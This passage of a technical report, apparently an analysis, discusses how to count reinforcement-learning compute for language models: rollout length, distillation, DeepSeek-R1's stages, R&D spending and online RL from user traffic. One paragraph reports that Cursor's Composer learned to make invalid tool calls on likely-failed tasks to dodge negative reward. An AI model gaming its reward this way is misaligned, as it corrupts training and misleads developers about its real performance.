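Mean rollout length is usually the most important missing number, because the compute estimate is proportional to it and nothing else in a typical report determines it. MiniMax raised its output limit in stages from 40,000 tokens to 80,000, and one signal for moving to the next stage was that the longest 1% of outputs were approaching the limit. That is evidence about the longest rollouts, but the mean could be 5,000 tokens or 30,000.

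The mean is even harder to guess when a run mixes different kinds of tasks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for math and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. If we treat these medians as averages, raising software engineering from 10% to 30% of a mix of the two would roughly double the mean duration. A developer can keep steps, prompts and group size constant and still use twice as much compute by changing the mix.

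Discarded rollouts affect an estimate made by counting operations but not one based on GPU-hours, which already include the time spent generating them. MiniMax dropped uniform groups, as many developers do. If it discarded 60% of its tokens, the compute per trained token would rise from 10 FLOP per parameter to 13. Ignoring this increase would cause a modest error compared with the error in mean length, which could be wrong by a factor of three. The error from discarded rollouts is larger if the developer publishes a token count without specifying whether it includes them.

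Grader size matters only if the grader handles many of the rollouts. MiniMax used a generative reward model for its general tasks, which made up about 25,000 of roughly 160,000 prompts. If this model had five times as many active parameters as the policy and processed every general rollout in full, grading would add 10 FLOP per policy parameter per token on those rollouts, or about 1.6 averaged over all rollouts. Total compute would rise by 16%, or somewhat more if the grader also generated reasoning. In a run made up mostly of essays or open-ended questions, the same grader could double the total.

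A compute estimate based on GPU-hours has a different weakness, because it covers graders only if the developer counted their hardware. The 140,000 GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra might not include the GPUs that ran the judge, but the judge was so small that including them would barely change the total.

### Learning from another model's reasoning

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a strong reasoning model whose RL stage took only a few hours on 32 GPUs, but Phi-4 had already learned to reason from o3-mini's examples before that stage. The examples contained 8.3 billion distinct tokens, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on 16 billion tokens, counting repeats. This took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 17 times the highest estimate for the RL stage at a mean length of 10,000 tokens.

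RL still raised the average score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, from 63% to 78%. But Phi-4-reasoning was already strong before RL, and Microsoft found that training beyond 90 steps brought no further gains. This suggests the model may have been near its ceiling, though the length limit could also have held it back.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra also started with fine-tuning, on data that included 3.9 million reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. If these averaged 8,000 tokens, one pass over them took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as the whole RL stage. Nvidia says that fine-tuning brought the model close to R1's performance and that the model needed RL to improve further. Nvidia did no reasoning RL on the two smaller Llama-Nemotron models, partly because early experiments suggested that distillation worked better for them.

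*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also started from models distilled from R1, which had 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. This suited its experiments because it kept the fine-tuning constant. But the compute used in such a run is only the amount needed to improve a model that can already reason.

Whether to include the teacher's RL depends on the purpose of the estimate. The total compute Microsoft or Nvidia used doesn't include it, just as it doesn't include the pretraining of an existing judge model. But an estimate of how much RL it takes to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model has to include it, because the student learned much of what that RL taught the teacher. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. Epoch AI therefore warned that the small RL stages of Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron might be a poor guide to models like o1 and o3.

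DeepSeek-V3.2's teachers were specialist models that DeepSeek trained for this purpose from the same base model, so their RL belongs in V3.2's total under either approach. Models trained on the specialists' data performed almost as well as the specialists, and the final RL stage closed the remaining gap. An estimate that counted only that final stage would understate V3.2's RL compute, for the same reason that Phi-4's RL compute looks too small.

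## Multi-stage pipelines and experimental runs

Like DeepSeek-V3.2, many released models come out of several training runs, some of which only supplied data or helped the developer decide what to try next. A model's RL compute can therefore have several correct values, depending on which runs you count. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest value is 3.6 times the lowest.

### R1's stages

DeepSeek made R1 in five stages:

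1. **R1-Zero.** DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 by RL alone.
2. **Cold-start data.** R1-Zero often mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek sampled several of its rollouts for each of several thousand prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3's base version on these examples.
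3. **First RL run.** This run started from the fine-tuned model and used only prompts that programs could grade.
4. **New fine-tuning data.** The model from the first RL run wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
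5. **Final RL run.** This run added the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the cost in three parts, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

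These figures support at least three totals for R1. The last column compares each with the 2.664 million GPU-hours of V3's pretraining.

| What the total includes | GPU-hours | Ratio to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own runs | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1's own runs and data creation | 46,000 | 1.7% |
| All of these and R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.5% |

The first total is the compute a developer would need to repeat R1's training if they already had DeepSeek's data. The third is closer to what it took to get from V3's base version to R1. It includes data creation, which isn't strictly RL because it involves generating and filtering text without updating the policy. Excluding data creation, the total is 142,000 GPU-hours.

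The 41,000 hours attributed to R1's own runs presumably cover both RL runs, but only the second changed the released weights. DeepSeek started the second round of fine-tuning from V3's base version, not from the weights the first RL run produced, so that first run contributed only examples to the released model, as R1-Zero had. The cost table doesn't list the final run's hours separately.

The 5,000 GPU hours for data creation look plausible. The reasoning examples that DeepSeek kept contain about 4.1 billion tokens. An H800 averages 1,850 tokens per second when serving DeepSeek's customers. At that rate, 5,000 GPU hours would produce 33 billion tokens, or about eight for each one kept. Some of the time also went to running V3, which edited and judged the examples.

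It is unclear whether the 41,000 GPU-hours include fine-tuning, but fine-tuning takes few hours by comparison. The full set of 800,000 examples has 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through it two or three times. At the speed of V3's pretraining, that takes 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours.

### What R1's table leaves out

Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 GPUs. The table has no entry for this work. If the pilot model was dense, using all its weights for every token, training it took 81% as many operations per token as training R1-Zero.

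DeepSeek doesn't report how long the pilots lasted. At the same utilization, a pilot that processed as many tokens as R1-Zero would have needed more GPU-hours, because an A100 has about a third of an H800's 16-bit peak speed. Shorter pilots would have been enough to show that the method worked, so the pilots may have used far fewer GPU-hours than that.

The table also omits other experiments in the supplement. In one, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for sticking to one language, and its graphs cover about 5,000 steps. Another graph covers about 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. If this was a separate run, the table omits it too.

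DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's 800,000 examples, without further RL. By the 6ND rule, this took roughly 0.7–1.0 × 10²² FLOP for all six, compared with the recount of 1.9 × 10²² for R1-Zero.

### Specialists and continued checkpoints

R1's pipeline is simple compared with newer ones, such as V3.2's with its six specialists and V4's with more than ten. The compute needed to combine specialists depends on the method. If the specialists started from the same model, the developer can try averaging their weights. Averaging ten dense models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 10¹² operations, as many as one of them uses to generate five tokens.

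Generating examples with the specialists takes more compute. If the student is the same size as the specialist, generating each token and training on it takes 8N FLOP, or more if the developer discards bad answers, as in R1's fourth stage.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own rollouts, a teacher computes the probability of each token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. With a teacher of the same size, this takes 10N FLOP per token, the same as RL with a reference model. If ten such teachers process every rollout, the total rises to 28N.

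Whether on-policy distillation counts as RL is debatable. The student learns from graded samples of its own output, which fits the definition used here, but the grade measures agreement with a teacher rather than success at the task. A developer could reasonably count this compute as either RL or distillation, so developers who publish an RL total should state whether it includes on-policy distillation.

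Counting only the released model's own runs can leave out most of the compute when a developer distills several specialists into one model. Suppose each of ten specialists takes 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, and distilling them into one model takes another 50,000. The released model's own training accounts for 50,000 of the 1.05 million GPU-hours, and if distillation doesn't count as RL, the model has no RL compute of its own. A developer who averaged the specialists' weights instead would have used almost the same amount of RL, but all of it would have gone into training the weights that were averaged to make the released model.

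Other developers keep training the same checkpoint from one release to the next. Olmo 3.1 Think therefore has two valid figures for RL compute: 113,000 GPU-hours for the extension added in the new release, and an estimated 140,000 for all its RL, including the earlier runs.

Cumulative totals can't be added across releases. If a developer splits one RL run into five stages of 100,000 GPU-hours each and publishes a model after each stage, the cumulative totals are 100,000, 200,000 and so on up to 500,000. They sum to 1.5 million GPU-hours, three times the 500,000 the developer used.

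### When one run feeds several products

The same error occurs when one precursor contributes to several models. R1-Zero's rollouts helped produce R1's first fine-tuning data. DeepSeek used the later dataset to train R1 and the six smaller models, and it also released R1-Zero. If a database counted R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours toward each of these eight models, its total would include the same work eight times, as 808,000 GPU-hours.

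Dividing the compute equally among the eight models would give each about 12,600 GPU-hours, and the shares would add up to the correct total. But then R1's RL compute would fall whenever DeepSeek made another model from the same data, even though R1 itself hadn't changed. Dividing the compute in proportion to the data each model used has the same problem and requires records that outsiders don't have.

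It makes more sense to list the precursor once, with the models that depend on it, and to choose the total that fits the question. An estimate of the compute needed to build R1 from a pretrained model should include all of R1-Zero. A total for all of DeepSeek's models should include R1-Zero once. An estimate of the compute needed to train a seventh small model on the existing dataset should leave it out.

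Two models can also depend on each other. DeepSeek used the finished V3 model to edit and judge training data for R1, while its V3 report describes using a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. If each model's total included all the compute behind the other, the calculation would be circular. Listing runs instead of models avoids this, because each run started and ended at a particular time.

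### Epoch AI's convention, tested on R1

Epoch AI's database has one column for total training compute and another for fine-tuning. The total includes pretraining and any pretrained base model that the developer used as a component. A later stage counts as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if it is clearly a separate phase that starts from a pretrained model.

R1 was built on the base version of V3, whose training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. R1's fine-tuning and RL started from that model, so their compute is counted separately. They used 41,000 GPU-hours, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP if they ran at the same utilization as R1-Zero.

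R1-Zero is harder to classify because it wasn't a pretrained base model and R1 didn't inherit its weights. A literal reading therefore leaves it out of both columns. Including it would more than triple the fine-tuning figure, to about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, but would change total training compute by less than 1%.

So the convention works for its main purpose, comparing models by total compute, but isn't precise enough to measure RL. It is even less informative about RL for R1's smaller versions. The 32-billion-parameter version's total would include the pretraining compute of its Qwen base model and about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP of fine-tuning, but wouldn't show that RL contributed to its reasoning ability.

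Adding up the database's totals would also count shared base models more than once. For example, V3's pretraining compute belongs in the totals for V3, R1-Zero and R1. In their Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) counted a base model's compute only once when a company released both the base model and a fine-tuned version. They needed a different rule because they were adding up a company's spending, while the database describes one model at a time.

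The choice of what to count mattered less when pretraining used most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. It also notes that regulators' counts often leave out distillation, synthetic data and reward models.

### How much goes to experiments

Even a complete list of precursors leaves out runs that contributed no weights or data to the released model. Developers run pilots, compare settings, and restart or abandon runs that go wrong.

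The study by Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GB200 GPU-hours, a rare figure for RL alone. Its longest run used 100,000. They first compared design choices in runs of 3,500–4,000 GPU-hours, because some settings became unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices and tested each one by removing it from the combination in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours. If each of the method's eight components needed one such run, this step took 128,000 GPU-hours, more than the longest run. The Llama 4 Scout run used another 50,000.

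So for every GPU-hour in the longest run, the study used at least three for other work. This ratio shouldn't be applied to a commercial model. The study's purpose was to compare methods, and a developer who adopts the published method doesn't have to repeat the comparisons. But a developer working on a new kind of task may have to run many experiments that no one has published.

The evidence for whole companies comes from spending. Denain and Wu report Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu's own estimates for two Chinese companies use spending figures from stock market filings.

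| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP to GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases the model.

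The MiniMax figure is particularly uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models from the training cost lowers its share of the R&D total to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the money spent on developing them.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A more convincing result is that final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

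However, a run's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. Experiments often use hardware less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 35% utilization, and everything else runs at 15%, final runs account for about 21% of the FLOP. RL can reverse this effect, because a final RL run may use its hardware less efficiently than a pretraining experiment.

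The cost estimates also depend on RL utilization, which Denain and Wu give as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the same number of RL operations about three times as expensive.

None of these percentages isolates RL, because the final runs include pretraining and the remaining spending supports every kind of research. A final RL run may also account for little of a company's R&D compute spending. The RL stage of MiniMax's M1 cost $534,700, less than 0.4% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute over the year. Some of the remainder certainly went to other RL runs, but the filing doesn't show how much.

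OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its R&D compute, but that doesn't justify multiplying R1's 147,000 GPU-hours by ten to estimate its total development compute. OpenAI's figure covers the whole company for a year. Many of the company's experiments served several models, and others may have served none.

### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic published figures on its use of compute twice in autumn 2026, first in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company proposed tracking how much R&D its AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

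According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary (Park, 2026), safety research used 6% of the compute for AI R&D and 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D during the week of July 13–20. In AI-led work, Claude carries out most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the same 6% but, unlike Park, describes the 12% as AI-led work's share of all R&D compute. Park's version seems more likely because the measurement is meant to show how much compute goes to safety.

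IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that the 6% doesn't measure overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. A single week can also be unrepresentative, since the percentages could be quite different a month later if a large training run started or ended that week.

The second set of figures comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

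These categories separate R&D from customer service, safety from other research, and AI-led work from the rest, but not pretraining from RL or final runs from experiments. A large R&D share could therefore reflect a huge final RL run, thousands of small ones, or mostly pretraining. One set of figures also covers a week of computing and the other six months of spending, so multiplying the 6% by the R&D bill would give only a very rough estimate of spending on safety compute.

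### Three lines instead of one total

Developers could avoid most of this confusion by publishing three figures:

- **Final lineage** covers runs whose weights carry over into the released model.
- **Precursors** are runs that supplied data, grades or teacher probabilities for the final lineage, but no weights.
- **Experiments** are runs that only informed the developer's decisions, including pilots, comparisons and failed attempts.

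Each line should separate pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and data generation, and give both FLOP and GPU-hours. For R1's post-training, the available GPU-hours would look like this:

| Line | R1's runs | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Final lineage | Second round of fine-tuning, final RL run | Part of the 41,000 |
| Precursors | R1-Zero, data creation, first RL run | 106,000, plus the rest of the 41,000 |
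| Experiments | Pilots on A100s, comparisons of methods | Unpublished |

Under these definitions, at least 72% of the 147,000 GPU-hours went to precursors. The usual description of R1-Zero as a separate model hides this.

Some runs would still be hard to classify. The RL used to train ten specialists belongs in the final lineage if the developer averages their weights, but under precursors if the developer distills them. Anyone comparing the two resulting models should therefore add final-lineage and precursor compute together. A pilot can also change category if its rollouts turn out to be good enough to use as training data. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, the steps before the checkpoint belong in the final lineage, and the developer should report the lost steps alongside it as waste.

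Compute used for experiments is the hardest to assign to a model, since one comparison may influence every model the company trains afterwards. It seems better to report this compute for the whole company each quarter. Dividing it among models would require arbitrary decisions, and developers could understate a flagship model's compute by assigning its experiments to something else.

Large developers could collect much of this information automatically. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with its type, the chips, the model and the data. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. A log for RL accounting would need one more field, listing the earlier runs that supplied each job's weights or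 data.

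## Learning from deployment, when serving users is also training

In ordinary RL, the generator produces rollouts only for training, so their compute clearly counts as training. Some developers now also train on answers that their models gave to real users, which is one form of online RL. These answers are used as rollouts a few hours after the users receive them. It is unclear whether generating them counts as training, serving customers or both, so they have no obvious place in a log of training jobs.

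### From a user's reaction to new weights

The developer deploys a version of the model and logs each request, the model's output and what the user did next. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and the trainer updates the weights. The developer then deploys the new version to collect the next batch of logs. Users take the place of both the environment and the grader, so these rollouts may need no sandbox or judge. But a live request normally gets only one answer, whereas GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same prompt.

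The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

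0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting an edit only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. A system like this also needs a rule for when to treat no response as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which recreates the method with open-source software, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds.

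Cursor's algorithm needs samples from the current policy, so after each update Cursor must deploy the new weights to collect them. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the stated volume, Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, but it doesn't say how many it trains on.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting Tab model to September 12, 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before, so almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

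Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, and announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, updates the weights, and tests the result for regressions before deploying it. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two effects are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or error margins for them.

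The choice of which logs to discard affects what a model learns as well as how much compute training uses. Cursor at first dropped examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by training on those examples as failures, which also increased the share of served tokens used for training.

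Online RL hasn't replaced training on simulated tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

### Other cases and proposals

Meta has described two systems that learn from live traffic but generate new rollouts for training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's responses. About 0.1% of messages received one. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. If the 100,000 examples with hearts were all different, they came from roughly 100 million messages.

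The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on its own new responses rather than on those messages. It generated four responses to each prompt, and the trainer used the best one. About 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 would produce about 5 million responses, if the batch size counts prompts. Each round of training took 256 H100s one to two days, or 6,100 to 12,300 GPU-hours. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, though too much weight could teach the model to add lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to the end of its messages.

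*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chat characters, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta filtered and sampled the traffic because there was too much to use all of it. In the RL stage, the model received users' conversation histories as prompts and generated new final responses. Prompts from the latest model's traffic worked better than prompts from earlier versions' traffic, raising engagement among active users by 10.6%. The model generated its own responses in both runs, so the gain came from the fresher prompts alone.

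A rising acceptance rate doesn't show that a company uses online RL. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for Copilot's code suggestions and says that developer feedback drove the work, but GitHub may have only used that feedback to decide what to improve. Garg and Li say that Applied Compute deploys its customers' models so that they can improve with use, but give no figures for this.

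Other work proposes continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that developers usually discard the experience models gain in deployment. It proposes extracting lessons from that experience, training them into the weights and redeploying the model. This would require neither numerical rewards, which real tasks rarely provide, nor access to the user's own systems. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may not reliably justify a lasting change to the model, or may justify one only for certain tasks. A developer who took this into account would train on a smaller fraction of the logs.

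In an interview with Latent Space, Cursor researcher Ashvin Nair said that Tab was already being updated every two hours. He presented models that permanently store a single experience in their weights as the next paradigm. Learning of this kind is still far from routine. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named a failure to solve continual learning as one possible reason for slow progress over the next decade.

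### Three ways to count the same day

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 billion tokens a day for customers, and the developer trains once on 5% of them. Leaving out prompts and attention, serving takes 2 × 10²² FLOP a day. The updates take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 5 billion tokens. Generating those tokens took 1 × 10²¹ FLOP of the serving total.

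The table shows three possible rules for the day's RL compute. The GPU-hours assume H200s at 30% utilization for updates and 10% for serving.

| Rule | What it includes | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Updates | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,800 |
| Tokens used | Updates and generation of the tokens trained on | 4 × 10²¹ | 5,600 |
| All serving | Updates and all generation | 2.3 × 10²² | 59,000 |

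The extra-cost rule makes sense for budgeting because the developer would have had to answer the customers anyway, so training added only the compute for the updates. Under this rule, training and serving compute also add up to the true total of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Adding them under the tokens-used rule would count 1 × 10²¹ FLOP twice.

However, counting only the extra compute that training requires makes similar training runs look different. A competitor who used simulated users to generate the same 5 billion tokens would report 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same updates. A developer could therefore reduce its reported RL compute by a quarter, to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, just by moving generation into a product. If a developer offers free access partly to collect data, some of the serving also exists because of training, and outsiders can't tell how much. The 3 × 10²¹ FLOP figure is a minimum, because it leaves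 out grading, tests of each new version and any separate pass to recompute old probabilities.

The tokens-used rule applies equally to real and simulated users, but it needs a definition of "used". Ordinary RL accounting includes discarded rollouts, so one could argue for also counting the 95% of answers that never reached the trainer. With d = 0.95, the general formula gives 2/0.05 + 6 = 46 FLOP per parameter per trained token, or 2.3 × 10²² for the day, the same as the all-serving figure. But these answers had already served customers, whereas a discarded rollout in ordinary RL has no other purpose. A reasonable compromise is to count the answers that the developer selected for training, including any that it later dropped. If it selected 6% and then dropped a sixth of those because they were too old, generation would count as 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

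There are two reasonable arguments for counting all serving. First, useful reactions can be so rare that a developer needs enormous traffic to collect them, as Meta did with its hearts. Second, outsiders are more likely to know a product's request volume than the fraction used for training, so counting all serving gives them an upper bound. But it is a poor estimate of RL compute because it depends mostly on the product's popularity. If traffic doubled and the developer still trained on 5 billion tokens a day, the total would rise from 2.3 × 10²² to 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, even though the model learned from no more data.

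The tokens-used rule is the best of the three for comparing online RL with other RL. The choice of rule would matter less if developers reported the shared generation separately, so that readers could include it or leave it out. The choice matters more in GPU-hours, where the shared generation doubles the total in the example, than in FLOP, where it adds a third.

### Shadow traffic, extra samples and old logs

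In shadow traffic, a developer sends copies of live requests to a second model whose answers customers never see. If that model answered 5% of the requests in the example, it would use an extra 1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This compute belongs in the RL total if the answers become rollouts, and under experiments if the developer only wants to test the model. In an A/B test, customers receive answers from both versions. Meta typically gave each version in its chat tests 10% of traffic, and generating those answers was ordinary serving unless they later became training data.

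Extra answers generated for comparison also count under every rule. Suppose the service in the example generates three more answers to each request it selects for training, and the customer sees only one of the four. The extra answers take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even if the trainer updates on only one answer per request, the three totals become 6 × 10²¹, 7 × 10²¹ and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Han and colleagues' method generated all four responses for training, so the policy's rollouts don't raise the boundary problem. If the responses are equally long, generating them takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, and the update takes another 6, before counting the reward and reference models. Nie and colleagues also drew candidate answers for fine-tuning from 405-billion-parameter models, although Meta deployed only 70-billion-parameter ones. The larger models used almost six times as many operations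 per token, and none of that compute served users.

Developers can also train on logs months after collecting them. If a developer reuses its own model's answers, the second use should add only the compute for the updates. Training on the example's 5 billion tokens again a month later would raise the tokens-used total for that batch from 4 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows that even old logs from elsewhere can be useful. It trains on WildChat, a collection of conversations published in 2024, by comparing a model's original behavior with what it would have done after seeing the user's next message. That comparison needs at least one more forward pass, but the conversations were generated long before.

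Grok 4.5 is a much larger case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it in July 2026. Cursor, which trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering users' interactions with codebases and software tools. For a new model, such logs are existing text, much like a pretraining dataset, so it makes sense to count 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and leave out the compute used to generate the text. Including that compute would require knowing which model wrote each answer, and people and software tools wrote some of the text.

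Fresh data may become harder to distinguish from old logs. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before the user returns. With a new version every five hours, feedback that arrives after ten hours applies to a model two versions old.

### A model with no final version

A five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 versions a year, so the training compute of Composer has no fixed value. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a smaller case. Developers trained NeuralOS, a model that simulates a computer's screen, on scripted interactions for two months before putting it online. They then fed 14 days of user data into an ongoing fine-tuning run and kept uploading new checkpoints to the live site. This was not RL, but it is similarly unclear when to stop counting the training compute.

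The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning during a deployment, learning from its data between deployments, and improvement over repeated deployments. This distinction works well for Meta's chat models, whose versions were weeks or months apart. When versions are only hours apart, the compute total for each version is too small to be informative, and a running total is more useful.

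The running total needs a date because it grows with each day of online RL. Suppose the developer in the example pretrained its model on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, launched it with no online RL, and then ran the same online RL every day for a year. The RL total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (18% of pretraining compute) by the extra-cost rule, 1.5 × 10²⁴ (24%) by tokens used, and 8.4 × 10²⁴ (140%) by all serving.

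A developer could publish the running total on a fixed date each quarter, along with the current daily rate. Updates that fail pre-deployment tests should appear separately as experiments, because the released weights don't include them. If the developer later trains a new model from scratch, the running total should restart at zero, even if the new model learns from the old one's logs.

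## Reading closed developers' statements about RL compute

Closed developers, which sell access to their models and keep the weights private, rarely publish totals of any kind. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in December 2026 that revealing training compute has a competitive cost, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders mostly have to work with a chart without units, a remark in an essay or an upper limit. Four questions help to decide what such a statement supports:

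- Which stage does it cover: pretraining, fine-tuning, RL or all of them?
- Which unit does it use: FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars or none?
- What is it relative to: another model, the same model's pretraining, a legal threshold?
- Does it include generation, grading and experimental runs?

Most statements answer one or two of these questions. The rest have to stay unanswered, because a wrong guess about the unit alone can change the estimated RL share by a factor of five.

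### OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3

In its livestream announcement of o3, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult math competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 has ten times the compute of the final o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters didn't explain anything beyond what was on the chart, so viewers had to work out which stage of training the horizontal axis covers.

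Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis almost certainly shows RL compute, not total compute. The first version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had used 10²⁶ FLOP, that version of o1 would have used 10²² FLOP. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters could process only 45 billion pretraining tokens with that much compute, 0.3% of what V3 processed. Frontier models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model that had barely started pretraining would be very unlikely to solve a quarter of it. A total-compute axis would also mean that OpenAI trained many versions of o1 with mostly unfinished pretraining, which makes little sense.

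There is some further evidence in the base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If o1 and o3 share a pretraining run that took P, and their RL took R₁ and R₃, a tenfold increase in total compute would mean

P + R₃ = 10 × (P + R₁), so R₃ = 9P + 10R₁

If the tenfold increase covered pretraining and RL together, OpenAI would have had to use more than nine times as much compute for o3's RL as for pretraining GPT-4o, only four months after releasing o1. A tenfold increase in RL compute alone is much easier to believe.

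But a ratio between two RL runs doesn't tell us the size of either. If P is the same for both models, all of these are compatible with the chart:

| o1's RL relative to pretraining | o3's RL relative to pretraining | Growth in total compute from o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
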